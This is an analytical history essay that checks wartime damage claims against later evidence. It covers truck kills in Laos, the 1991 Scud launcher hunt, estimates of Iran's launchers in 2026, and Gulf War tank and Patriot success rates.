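The two figures for 1970–71 are hard to reconcile. Rosenau took the 25,000 from a book by James William Gibson, a critic of the war. That figure covers an extra month, which could explain much of the difference if it includes damaged trucks. But the extra month cannot explain a count of 25,000 destroyed when officers at the time spoke of about 10,000. The official history is the safer source here, and its figure is already large enough to raise doubts.

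### What counted as a destroyed truck

Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, accepted the claims at face value. He didn't count a truck as killed "if the thing didn't blow or burn". This rule probably excluded many near misses, but a crew several thousand feet up in the dark saw a flash or a fire and had to infer that it came from a truck.

The North Vietnamese left petrol-soaked rags along the trail so that pilots would see flames and believe they had hit a real target. They also played recordings of truck engines to the acoustic sensors. A crew could bomb a place where the sensors had picked up engine noise, see a fire and report a kill in good faith, even though there was no truck within a mile.

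Even a real hit might not destroy the truck. In 1970–71 the AC-130's heaviest guns were 40-millimetre, and according to Nalty, only the 105-millimetre howitzer, which the Air Force installed later, always destroyed a truck in one hit. The trail also had repair depots, and a damaged truck that was repaired and hit again a month later counted twice. The combined figure for trucks "destroyed or damaged" could therefore exceed the number of trucks in Laos even if every report was true, although the figure for trucks destroyed could not exceed the number that the North Vietnamese had there or sent there.

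AC-130 crews taped the pictures from their television and infrared sensors to document their claims. These were the best-equipped aircraft in the campaign, yet photo interpreters who studied the tapes could confirm no more than half the reported hits. Fires and explosions blinded the cameras, so many of the unconfirmed hits may have been real. But even for the confirmed hits, there was no proof that the trucks were beyond repair.

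The Air Force later adopted new criteria and removed 1,500 trucks, about 7 per cent, from the season's total, leaving just over 19,000. Other officials thought the total should be cut by much more.

### More trucks than the enemy had

When the campaign ended in April 1971, analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that the North Vietnamese had about 3,375 trucks operating in southern Laos at any given time, and that 50 to 60 per cent of them drove each night. If crews really destroyed 10,000 trucks in less than seven months, they destroyed the entire fleet about three times and damaged every truck in it another three times on average, yet the drivers kept going.

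General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force earlier in the war, called the 1970–71 campaign the best up to that time. But he found it very difficult to assess the damage when claims at times came to twice the total truck inventory. In April 1971, the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that the Air Force's claimed total for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam.

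These comparisons depend on estimates of the fleet, which could have been too low. The Americans didn't know where many of the roads were, so analysts would have missed the trucks on them. But bombing could have destroyed 10,000 trucks only if the estimates were far too low or replacements arrived very fast.

Import figures can be used to test the second possibility. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought this ruled out a discrepancy large enough to discredit the claims at once, but didn't prove them.

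He has a point about the campaign as a whole. If about half of the 46,000 trucks were destroyed rather than damaged, as in 1970–71, the total destroyed is 23,000. North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, and in 1971 it ordered as many from the Soviet Union alone as it had from all its suppliers the year before. Imports over the four years would then total perhaps 24,000 or somewhat more.

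But then nearly every imported truck must have burned in Laos, leaving almost none to replace trucks that wore out on terrible roads or to supply the large invasion of South Vietnam in March 1972. Nalty thinks the invasion is the likelier reason for the extra orders in 1971, since North Vietnam's total imports almost tripled that year, far more than it needed to replace losses on the trail. The match is also much worse for 1970–71 alone. At 6,000 a year, about 3,500 new trucks would have arrived while American crews claimed 10,000.

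### Discounting the claims

The Senate staff reported that most American officials, even Air Force officers, did not take the truck figures seriously and generally discounted them by about 30 per cent. The discount seems to have been more a habit than a calculation. It would leave about 14,600 trucks hit in 1970–71, some 7,000 of them destroyed, which is still twice the estimated fleet in southern Laos.

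The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, went much further, with a formula that discounted 75 per cent of pilots' claims. That formula would put the same season's total at about 5,200 trucks hit and 2,500 destroyed. North Vietnam could have replaced that many from its imports and still enlarged its fleet, so the harsher discount fits the other evidence better.

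The 75 per cent discount may not be right either. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the formula arbitrary, and the CIA, which said that its agents in the enemy's ranks refuted the Air Force's numbers, could also be wrong. A flat discount cuts the claims of a gunship crew with a clear tape by the same share as those of a crew that bombed through cloud. It may correct the total, but a commander cannot use it to find out which aircraft or weapon is working. Claims for particular aircraft could be badly misleading. The B-57G, a bomber that the Air Force had modified for night attack, got credit for 2,103 trucks in 1970–71, almost one for every hour on patrol. But Slay later called the aircraft a "disaster", and haze, fires and flares all interfered with its sensors.

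The CIA had also explained its doubts to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, when he asked in October 1970 how much the campaign had accomplished. Its reply, *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), described the results as almost inevitably subject to wide margins of error because they came mainly from pilots' reports made under difficult conditions. It estimated "effective truck losses" at 24 a day in the dry season of 1969–70, or roughly 4,400 over six months. The Air Force had claimed 10,000 trucks destroyed or damaged. The two figures need not conflict, since the CIA presumably counted a damaged truck as only a fraction of an "effective" loss.

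According to the memorandum, attack sorties by tactical aircraft also fell by half between the rainy seasons of 1969 and 1970, from 29,500 to 14,400, but the number of trucks reported destroyed rose by about 25 per cent. Crews were therefore claiming about two and a half times as many trucks per sortie, yet reports of secondary explosions and fires, which should come from burning cargo, fell by 25 per cent. There may be an innocent explanation, because truck traffic had been unusually light in 1969 and the gunships were improving, but the mismatch is still odd.

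### Where were the wrecks?

A burned truck leaves a wreck, so analysts could in principle have checked the claims against photographs taken the next morning. Destroying 10,000 trucks between 10 October 1970 and 30 April 1971 would have left about fifty wrecks a night. Defenders of the claims can argue that the North Vietnamese dragged the wrecks away before daylight.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete. About 100,000 people worked on the trail, and they repaired or bypassed bombed roads almost as fast as aircraft could cut them. They had good reason to clear blocked roads and hide evidence of convoy routes, and the jungle would have concealed much of what they left. A photograph in the official history shows a detour that drivers had made around a destroyed truck, so wrecks weren't always cleared. But a workforce of that size could surely have moved fifty wrecks a night across so large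 a network, so a shortage of wrecks in photographs would be only weak evidence against the claims.

If bombing had destroyed 10,000 trucks, the North Vietnamese would have needed 10,000 more to keep supplies moving, even if they towed the wrecks into the trees to hide them. Estimates of their fleet and imports make it unlikely that they could get that many.

Small American-led teams crossed into Laos and sometimes inspected bomb damage, but they couldn't settle how many trucks had been destroyed either. In the rainy season of 1970 they carried out 30 to 35 operations a month, most of them short because enemy troops reacted so strongly. The CIA found that only a handful produced significant information about the supply system.

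### How much got through?

Bombing trucks was meant to stop supplies, and estimates of how much got through differ even more. The Seventh Air Force reported that only 11.7 per cent of the 60,158 tons that entered Laos in the 1970–71 season got through. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, the Pentagon analyst whose totals for enemy dead appear in the body count debate, thought that more than two thirds of the cargo reached the battlefield. Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, said air power could impede no more than 10 or 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics. Thayer and Keegan were not speaking only of the 1970–71 season, but improved equipment can hardly explain so large a gap.

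Momyer's evidence was that the enemy had launched no major attack in the spring of 1971, when American troops were leaving and South Vietnam was vulnerable. A Pentagon review group had already pointed out that the enemy might be short of supplies, or might have plenty and be waiting for more Americans to go home. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded with tanks, artillery and large stocks of supplies, much of which had come through Laos undetected. General Lucius Clay, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force during the record season, asked his analysts how they had missed so much, and one of them, C. V. Sturdevant, answered that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about.

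## Did the 1991 Scud hunt destroy any mobile launchers?

The hunt may have destroyed a few of the vehicles from which Iraq fired its ballistic missiles, but nobody has confirmed even one. Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers, although Iraq probably started the war with fewer than 40. Iraq had little chance of replacing launchers during a six-week war, whereas North Vietnam could import trucks to replace those it lost in Laos. Unlike in Laos, inspectors also entered Iraq afterwards.

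### An inaccurate missile with a political target

Iraq's main missile was the Al-Hussein, a modified version of the Soviet Scud. To double the Scud's range to about 600 kilometres, Iraqi engineers had cut the payload from 800 kilograms to less than 180. About half the missiles would land more than two kilometres from the aiming point. American commanders saw little military use in them. Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, quotes General Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition, as calling the missiles "militarily irrelevant". Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who ran the air campaign, called them "lousy weapons".

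Saddam Hussein fired missiles at Israel to try to split the coalition. The first hit on 18 January 1991, a day after the air campaign began. Israel's policy was to answer attacks on its territory with force, and Rosenau explains that its aircraft would have had to cross Jordan, Saudi Arabia or Syria to reach Iraq. Coalition leaders feared that the Arab members would leave rather than fight on the same side as Israel.

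Washington sent Israel Patriot air-defence batteries and promised to hunt down the launchers. Horner later said the greatest pressure on him during the war was to stop the launches or at least reduce them. Israel proposed its own air and ground operations in western Iraq, but Washington refused. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney approved a plan to send in American special forces, though Schwarzkopf had seen little point in putting men on the ground to look for "nine, maybe ten trucks" in some 29,000 square miles of desert.

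Commanders therefore needed to show Israel that the hunt was working, whether or not they knew that it was.

### Finding one truck in the desert

The air planners had concentrated on 28 fixed launchers in western Iraq, which aircraft attacked on the opening night. Iraq never fired from them. It had already moved its mobile launchers into hiding, probably most of them by the end of August 1990. Kipphut suspects that the fixed sites were an elaborate deception. There was a precedent in the Second World War, when Allied photo interpreters found 96 large launch sites for German V-1 flying bombs in France. After heavy bombing, the Germans used no more than two of them and fired from small, camouflaged sites instead.

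Planners also assumed that a mobile launcher would need hours to prepare and would be detectable while it did so. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire, but the Iraqis had cut this to less than half an hour. They avoided radio, probably sending orders by landline or courier, and fired more than 80 per cent of their missiles at night. Between launches they hid the vehicles in gullies, culverts and aircraft shelters, and under motorway bridges. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in December 1990 that the crews had dispersed, that they would need no more than an hour to launch, and that finding them would be very difficult if not impossible.

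A launch is visible from far away, so pilots hoped to catch the launcher as it left. But a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes. A pilot who didn't know which way it had gone had to search a circle of about 78 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992).

The pilot also had to recognise the launcher when he found it. Iraq's decoys were so good that UN observers on the ground could not tell them from real launchers by eye beyond 25 yards. Ordinary traffic was nearly as much of a problem, because a fuel tanker looked much like a launcher on infrared or radar. Both are long, heavy vehicles with a warm engine and a cylinder on the back.

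The Air Force knew about the recognition problem before the war. In late 1990, in trials called Touted Gleem, it sent three types of strike aircraft to look for a real Scud launcher at night and gave the crews its precise coordinates. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, reports that the crews had less than an even chance of finding it on their sensors. The testers called the launcher "virtually impossible to find" when the missile was lying flat on its vehicle, as it would be except around a launch.

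The U.S. Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey counted 42 occasions on which crews of orbiting strike aircraft saw a Scud launch. On only eight of them could the crew locate the target well enough to drop a weapon. On the other 34, the crew saw the missile take off but could not pick out the vehicle that had fired it when they reached the spot. There is no proof that any of the eight attacks hit a launcher.

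Israeli officers blamed the tactics, because coalition aircraft usually stayed above 15,000 feet and orbited near the launch areas rather than over them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also thought a veteran F-15E crew had a pretty good chance of finding a launcher if they knew its position to within a kilometre or two. The survey's analysts disagreed. They thought the main limit was the aircraft's sensors, and that telling a crew a missile had just left a particular square mile was generally not enough. The test results favour the survey's view, because those crews had exact coordinates and nobody was shooting at them. Flying lower might have helped by day, but the Iraqis mostly fired at night.

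### The claims

During the war, American commanders announced that aircraft had knocked out 30 fixed launchers and 16 mobile ones, Time reported. Aircrews claimed far more mobile launchers, about 80 by the survey's reconstruction. A-10 pilots alone claimed 51, though some of these may have been launchers for short-range battlefield rockets. Special forces claimed at least nine to eleven more. Kipphut puts the total claimed by aircrews and special forces at about 100.

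Commanders may have discounted the crews' reports, or they may have announced the figure of 16 before most of the claims came in. Either way, 16 was far more believable than the crews' total. The figure for fixed launchers was harder to excuse. It exceeded the 28 that intelligence had identified in western Iraq, even though these launchers could not move and any photograph would show them. Mark Crispin Miller, a critic of the war at Johns Hopkins University, later wrote that the bombing had destroyed only 12 of the 28, while 14 had slight damage and two were untouched.

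On 30 January 1991 Central Command showed reporters a video that an F-15E had recorded the night before. Schwarzkopf credited F-15Es with destroying as many as ten mobile launchers that night. Briefers were confident that at least three of the vehicles on the tape were launchers, and possibly seven. Analysts who later discussed the tape with the survey team thought the vehicles were far more likely to be commercial fuel trucks. The crew had probably hit what they aimed at, but the video could not prove what the vehicles were, because it recorded the same infrared picture the crew had relied on.

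Special forces based some of their claims on a closer view. British teams of about eight men had been working in western Iraq since 20 January, and the Americans joined them on 7 February. They hid by day and searched by night, the British mostly in Land Rovers. One British sergeant recalled that a launch's fireball was visible from thirty miles away across flat desert. The teams could call in aircraft, but the bombs arrived 50 minutes or more after the British had identified a target, so some of the British attacked vehicles themselves with shoulder-fired missiles.

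Senior American officers credited their teams with destroying up to a dozen mobile launchers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992), a retired general wrote that commandos had found nine under a single bridge on the road from Baghdad to Amman. That would have been at least a quarter of Iraq's launchers in one place, which seems inconsistent with what else is known about how carefully the Iraqis dispersed them. American teams did not go back to inspect the targets that aircraft had hit, because they expected to find Iraqi troops there. They could therefore be almost as uncertain about the results as the pilots were.

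### How large was the hunt?

Accounts of the hunt give its size as about 1,500 or about 2,500, and both numbers are right because they count different things. The survey counted 1,460 strikes, or attacks in which aircraft released weapons against a target connected with Iraq's missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 2,493 sorties, or individual flights. This figure includes about 1,000 patrols whose crews found no launcher and bombed something else, and some support flights by aircraft carrying sensors. Kipphut gives a daily range of 75 to 160 sorties, which would come to at least 3,200 over the war. He compares it with planned sorties, so it may include flights that commanders diverted or cancelled.

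Only about 215 of the 1,460 strikes, or 15 per cent, were reported attacks on mobile launchers. Nearly half hit fixed sites or structures, such as culverts and bridges, where launchers might have been hiding, and about 30 per cent hit factories and other support facilities. If most of the aircrews' 80 claims came from the 215 attacks on mobile launchers, crews reported a kill for every two or three attacks, although other crews in the pre-war test had often failed even to find the target.

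### What the survey and the inspectors found

The survey team could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launcher. It thought a handful might have been lost, but "nowhere near the numbers reported during the war". Most of what crews had hit appeared to be decoys, tanker trucks or other objects with a similar signature. The team found no indisputable proof of a kill by aircraft "operating independently", which leaves open whether any launchers were destroyed by special forces or by aircraft they guided.

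The UN Special Commission, which the Security Council set up to eliminate Iraq's most dangerous weapons, counted the mobile launchers left after the war. Iraq declared 19. UN teams destroyed ten of these and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine.

| Figure | Mobile launchers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by aircrews and special forces | About 100 | Kipphut |
| Announced by commanders during the war | 16 | Time |
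| Pre-war estimates of Iraq's total | 12 to 22 | Kipphut |
| Estimate on the eve of the war | Mid-thirties | U.S. Air Force |
| Declared by Iraq after the war | 19 | U.S. Air Force |
| Confirmed as destroyed by aircraft | None | U.S. Air Force |

If Iraq started with 36 launchers and 19 survived, 17 are unaccounted for. All 17 could have been destroyed in the war, which is almost exactly the number commanders announced but only about a sixth of what crews and special forces claimed. The missing launchers could also have survived in hiding, or they might never have existed, since the estimate of 36 was uncertain, although the Pentagon later thought it was too low.

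The available counts suggest that the coalition destroyed very few of Iraq's Soviet-built launchers. The Soviets said they had sold Iraq eleven. According to an account that Rosenau cites, the UN commission found twelve after the war, along with seven that the Iraqis had built themselves. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Rosenau suspects that the postwar figures include parts as well as complete vehicles. But if the counts are roughly right, any losses were mainly among the Iraqi-built launchers, whose original number no outsider knew.

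These findings start from what Iraq chose to declare, so their reliability depends partly on Iraq's honesty. Inspectors saw ten working launchers, and those ten certainly survived. Inspectors could also confirm that the other nine no longer existed, but they seem to have relied largely on Iraq's word for when and how those launchers were destroyed. Iraq said that the coalition had failed to hit a single launcher and that its own people had scrapped the ones the UN had not destroyed. A UN spokesman said there was no evidence to disprove this, but that doesn't establish that it was true.

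Iraq had an obvious reason to boast that the hunt had failed. But it also had a reason to claim that American bombs had destroyed its launchers, because inspectors would then stop looking for them. It didn't use this excuse, which makes its declaration a little more believable. Iraq was not generally candid, and Robert Gates, then head of the CIA, said in December 1992 that it was still hiding missiles and launchers. Some of the inspectors agreed. But any hidden launchers had also survived the hunt, so if Gates was right, the coalition destroyed even fewer than the declarations suggest. A large number of kills could be missing from the declarations only if Iraq had started with many more launchers than anyone estimated, or had passed off bombed vehicles as ones it had scrapped.

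William Ritter and other UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher, and said many supposed launchers had turned out to be fuel trucks. Ritter, a Marine captain, had analysed the Scud threat at Schwarzkopf's headquarters during the war before joining the UN commission's staff. In June 1992 Pete Williams, the Pentagon's spokesman, conceded that the department had no satisfactory count of the fixed or mobile launchers it had destroyed.

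### Did the hunt suppress the launches?

Williams then proposed judging the hunt by whether it had interrupted or slowed the launches, which he considered more important than the "body count on Scud missiles". Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days of the war and 39 in the remaining 33 days, so the rate fell from almost five a day to little more than one. An Air Force history on GulfLINK, a military website with declassified records of the war, attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt.

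The launch rate is a reasonable measure. A crew hiding under a bridge from aircraft isn't firing, which protects people in Tel Aviv even if the launcher survives. But officials turned to the launch rate when they could not defend the kill claims, and a fall in the rate doesn't show what caused it.

Iraq's rate of fire cannot show that launchers were destroyed. Iraq never fired more than 14 missiles in a day, and at least 19 launchers survived the war. Those 19 could have fired every missile of the war, at an average of fewer than five each over six weeks, so a shortage of launchers did not limit Iraq's fire. Iraq did not run out of missiles either, since UN teams verified the destruction of about 140 of them after the war.

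During the war, the lower launch rate made the claims seem more credible than they were. The survey team thought the lull in launches during the third and fourth weeks had probably encouraged hopes that some of the reported kills were real. Commanders had many claims, some convincing video and a falling launch rate, all of which suggested that launchers were being destroyed. But they would have seen much the same evidence if crews had been blowing up fuel trucks while the launchers hid in culverts.

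The timing of the decline fits poorly with the claim that the hunt caused it. Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days, 33 of them in the first seven, so its daily rate was slightly higher in the last three, even though aircraft had been hunting over the launch areas around the clock since the third day. The rate then dropped sharply, stayed low for about two weeks and partly recovered. In the last eight days of the war, Iraq fired about as many missiles as in the second week. One of them hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 25 February and killed 28 Americans.

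Besides the daily totals, defenders of the hunt can point to a fall in the number of missiles that Iraq fired within three minutes of each other during the final eight days. This mattered because a large salvo could overwhelm the defences. The average weekly rate was also about 35 per cent lower than in 1988, when Iraq bombarded Iranian cities with little interference from the air. That comparison is weaker evidence, because in 1988 Iraq was trying to make Iran stop its missile attacks on Baghdad, and it may have had different reasons for firing or holding back in 1991.

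Special forces have a stronger claim to success, but Rosenau concludes that they did not seriously reduce the Scud threat. General Peter de la Billière, the senior British commander, said after the war that their operations had kept the Iraqis from deploying close enough to Israel to launch effectively, and that the Scud launches would otherwise have continued despite coalition control of the air. Rosenau compares launches from western Iraq, which were aimed at Israel, with launches from the south, which were aimed at Saudi Arabia. The teams searched only the west because there were too many Iraqi troops in the south. If the teams had made the difference, launches from the west should have fallen further, but Rosenau finds that the two rates were roughly the same after the first week.

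It is a good test, but his numbers are inconsistent. He writes that Iraq fired 26 missiles at Israel in the first week of the attacks. The total for the whole war was 40 to 42, which leaves about 15 for the following weeks, compared with some 40 aimed elsewhere. The 26 may cover a slightly longer period. Even if it covers the first ten days, about 15 of the remaining 39 missiles went to Israel and 24 to Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. By these figures, fire from the west fell further, as de la Billière would expect. The Iraqis may also have chosen to shift their fire towards the American troops gathering in Saudi Arabia, which would produce the same pattern.

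The American teams cannot have caused the main drop in the launch rate, because they arrived on 7 February, when the rate was already low. It rose again while they were there. The timing fits the British teams better, since they arrived in the first week.

The hunt probably slowed the launches somewhat by making crews move less often and prepare in a hurry, but nobody has measured by how much. Its effect on Israel may have mattered more. Rosenau argues that sending elite troops and the best strike aircraft helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war, and that this was a strategic success even though the hunt failed to eliminate the launchers. Israel did stay out, but American diplomacy and the Patriot batteries had the same purpose, so the hunt deserves only part of the credit.

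### Iran's launchers in 2026

In 2026 American forces had another chance to hunt mobile launchers, with 35 years of improvements in drones, satellites and guided weapons. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Fortune (2026) reported that officials gave several reasons, including preempting an Iranian ballistic missile attack.

On 6 May, during a ceasefire, President Trump told reporters that Iran's missiles were "mostly decimated" and that it had "probably 18, 19 percent" left, according to *US Official Says Iran Has 70% of Pre-War Missile Stockpile* (2026). The next day, Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump’s Hormuz Blockade for Months* that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles. It had also reopened nearly all its underground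 storage sites, repaired some damaged missiles and finished assembling others.

Trump's figure was for missiles, so it conflicts with the 70 per cent, not the 75. The article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted, was about a confidential CIA analysis delivered to policymakers that week. Three people familiar with the analysis said it had found that Iran retained significant missile capabilities. The exact percentages came from a U.S. official, according to a summary by Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. They may well be the CIA's, but it is safer to call them an official's account of American intelligence.

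The New York Times followed within a week with a report on classified assessments from early May. According to Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* (2026), which relayed the findings, about 70 per cent of Iran's mobile launchers and roughly the same share of its missiles had survived, and Iran could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. A second newspaper reporting nearly the same figure adds some support, but both were reporting on American intelligence from the same weeks, probably based on much of the same evidence.

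The administration rejected the reports. A White House spokesperson repeated that Iran had been "crushed" and said that anyone who thought it had rebuilt its military was delusional or a mouthpiece for its Revolutionary Guards. The acting Pentagon press secretary, Joel Valdez, called the coverage disgraceful, in remarks that Spill reproduced. Neither statement included a different count of launchers. The people who leaked the estimate may also have had motives, since it was relevant to whether the blockade of Iran would work and whether to resume the bombing.

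A leaked estimate is not a survey. In Iraq, UN teams stood next to the surviving launchers and destroyed them. In Iran, analysts had to estimate how many launchers there had been before the war and how many were left, and an error in either number changes the percentage. The American estimates for Iraq show how large such errors can be. If an agency believed that Iran had 400 launchers and that 100 were destroyed, it would report 75 per cent surviving. If Iran had really started with 600, the same losses would leave 83 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

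The estimate also doesn't show how well the hunt worked, because, as secretaryrofdefenserock points out, the public does not know how many sorties went after launchers. A survival rate of 75 per cent could mean that aircraft searched hard and mostly failed, as in 1991, or that commanders put most of their effort into other targets. The same writer nevertheless sees no reason to expect a different result from another two months of bombing, which is more than a single estimate can support. Iran is also harder to search than western Iraq because it is mountainous and its air defences could still threaten slow drones. If the estimate is right, though, Iran lost about a quarter of its launchers, a better result for the attackers than anyone has confirmed in Iraq.

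Some of the disagreement may come from confusing launchers that were destroyed with launchers that were only put out of action. In April, the New York Times reported that officials believed Iran could regain as much as 70 per cent of its pre-war missile arsenal, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). The word "regain" suggests that much of the arsenal was out of reach at the time, presumably behind blocked tunnel entrances. A launcher sealed inside a mountain cannot fire, so an official could fairly have left it out of Iran's usable force in April, and an analyst could just as fairly have counted it in May once Iranian crews had dug out the entrance.

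## How well did Gulf War tank and Patriot claims survive checking?

Neither set of claims survived checking well. Before the ground attack of February 1991, American commanders believed that aircraft had destroyed at least twice as many tanks in three Iraqi divisions as analysts later found destroyed in photographs. The official success rate of the Army's Patriot missile was nearly perfect during the war. By April 1992 the Army had cut it to 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel, and outside analysts thought the evidence too weak to support even those figures.

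Army staff checked the pilots' claims about tanks, while CIA analysts studied overhead images of the same tanks. The Army assessed its own Patriot missiles, and outsiders examined the evidence closely only after a congressional committee took an interest.

### A ground war tied to a percentage

General Schwarzkopf wanted air attacks to cut the Iraqi army to half its strength or less before he sent in ground troops. Overcounting destroyed tanks and guns would mean coalition soldiers met more of them than they expected, while undercounting would keep aircraft bombing wrecks and delay the ground attack.

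On 29 January, Lieutenant General John Yeosock, who commanded the Army's forces in the region, rated the six divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops, at 99 per cent strength. By then, F-16 fighters had flown 4,500 sorties against them and B-52 bombers another 360. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the rating was this high partly because Yeosock's staff counted only the claims of A-10 pilots, which excluded the F-16 and B-52 strikes.

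But the bombing had also gone badly. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who commanded the Air Force's fighter units, had seen the pilots' reports and cockpit video and admitted that poor reporting could not explain everything. Andrews, an Air Force officer, also found in the thesis *Airpower against an Army* that the early F-16 and B-52 attacks on the Guard had little success. Although Yeosock's staff had thrown away most of the evidence, they may still have come close to the truth.

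### From three quarters to one third

Air commanders then changed tactics and tried to get better evidence. On 5 February, F-111F crews began using 500-pound laser-guided bombs against individual tanks, which pilots called "tank plinking". The crew held a laser on the tank and the bomb homed in on the spot. Colonel Tom Lennon, who flew on the first mission, reported seven hits out of eight. The crews had video of their attacks, but one of Glosson's planners later wrote that Army staff took several days to accept the kills, even after seeing film of exploding tanks. By late February the F-111Fs were credited with up to 150 armoured vehicles a night.

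The A-10 carried no gun camera, so assessors had only the pilot's word. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* reports that Army intelligence officers began the war by accepting 75 per cent of the kills A-10 pilots claimed. CIA officials with access to satellite photographs complained that the pilots' reports were wildly wrong, and by the end of the war the official tallies included only one third of the claimed kills.

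Air & Space Forces Magazine also mentions credits of one half and one third, but as fractions of a kill per sortie, which would be a much harsher rule. A pilot who reported three tanks on one flight would get credit for one tank if staff accepted a third of his claims, but for only a third of a tank under the per-sortie rule. The Monitor's version is probably right for the A-10, because the Monitor names the aircraft and explains how the fraction changed.

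A separate rule for the A-10 made more sense than the single formula that intelligence agencies had applied to truck claims in Laos, because it allowed for the A-10's lack of a camera. But the fractions seem to have been based on judgement rather than any test. Investigators for the House Armed Services Committee found that commanders repeatedly changed their method during the six weeks of bombing because they doubted the figures. A commander comparing totals from one week to the next could therefore mistake a change in the rules for a change in the bombing.

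The CIA's count was lower because its analysts relied on visible damage. Satellites and U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could photograph a tank that had lost its turret or a track, but a guided weapon may leave only a small entry hole, as the Pentagon noted in its report on the war. The CIA's analysts therefore missed some destroyed tanks, although the pilots had also claimed some that survived.

Nobody resolved this disagreement before the ground attack. The Army tightened its rule for the A-10, which moved it part of the way towards the CIA's position. Its rating of the Republican Guard had fallen to 84 per cent by 6 February and to 66 per cent by 24 February, when the ground attack began. The rating for all Iraqi forces in the area was then 63 per cent, so even by the Army's figures the air campaign had not reached the 50 per cent goal. Schwarzkopf attacked anyway, and the coalition won so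 quickly that the count no longer mattered to the outcome.

### What the U-2 photographs showed

After the war, the House committee took three Republican Guard divisions as a test case. Before the ground attack, Central Command had estimated that aircraft had destroyed 388 of their tanks. Analysts who studied extensive U-2 photography concluded that this figure was at least 100 per cent and perhaps 134 per cent too high, which puts the real number between about 166 and 194. The committee called the wartime figures "astoundingly exaggerated". It also called assessing the air attacks on Iraqi armour the intelligence community's "greatest challenge" and its "greatest failure" of the war, as quoted in the Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993).

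Central Command made this error even though its staff already discounted pilots' claims. If the same error applied to all six Guard divisions and all their equipment, the Guard entered the ground war at about 83 to 85 per cent strength instead of 66. That is a large assumption, since the committee studied only tanks and only half the divisions, but the air campaign may have fallen that far short of its 50 per cent goal.

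The real number may well have been higher than 194, because the U-2 photographs were also taken from above and could also miss a tank with a small hole in it. But for 388 to be right, at least half of the destroyed tanks would have had to look intact, which is hard to believe when some of the bombs that crews used against tanks weighed 500 pounds. The 194 figure could also be too high, if analysts credited aircraft with any tanks that ground troops had destroyed.

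Counting wrecks also understated the bombing's effect. Iraqi crews learned to sleep away from their tanks. One prisoner said his tank had been his friend in the war with Iran, because he could sleep in it, but had become his enemy in this war. General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force's chief of staff, thought this effect on the crews mattered more than the physical destruction. A pilot could not claim an abandoned tank as a kill, and a photo interpreter would list it as undamaged, but it was out of action until a crew returned to it.

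Central Command also overestimated the number of Iraqi troops. The Pentagon had estimated that more than 500,000 were in the area. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the House committee thought there may have been as few as 183,000 when the ground war began, because the 42 divisions had arrived badly undermanned and then lost men to desertion, death and injury. Coalition troops therefore faced far fewer men than their commanders believed, but more working tanks. The Christian Science Monitor concluded that the error over tanks did no harm because American firepower was so superior, but that this advantage might be much smaller in a place such as Bosnia.

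Some people still defend Central Command's count. Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts*, an opinion piece about the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, says that the coalition destroyed 3,700 of Iraq's 4,280 main battle tanks and blames intelligence analysts for missing this. But Central Command's estimate from just after the war, roughly 3,800 tanks, included losses to ground attack as well as air attack. A total for the whole war cannot show how many tanks aircraft had destroyed before 24 February, the number the CIA and Central Command disagreed about.

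### Patriot's falling success rate

Patriot is a mobile air-defence missile that the US Army adapted in the 1980s to protect a limited area from short-range ballistic missiles. A fuze sets off the warhead near the target, and the fragments are meant to do the damage, so the missile does not need a direct hit. The anti-missile version was so new that the United States had only three when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. By January 1991 it had 480.

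Television broadcast the Patriot interceptions live, and military briefers confirmed what viewers thought they saw. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* gives the best-known wartime claims and the Army's later revision. The figures in between come from *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a study by a defence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress.

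| When | Who | Claimed success | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the war | Schwarzkopf | 33 of 33 | Time |
| During the war | President Bush | 41 of 42 | Time |
| May 1991 | Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee | 89% of Scuds in Saudi Arabia, 44% of warheads in Israel | Hildreth |
| December 1991 | US Army | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Hildreth |
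| April 1992 | US Army | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | Time |

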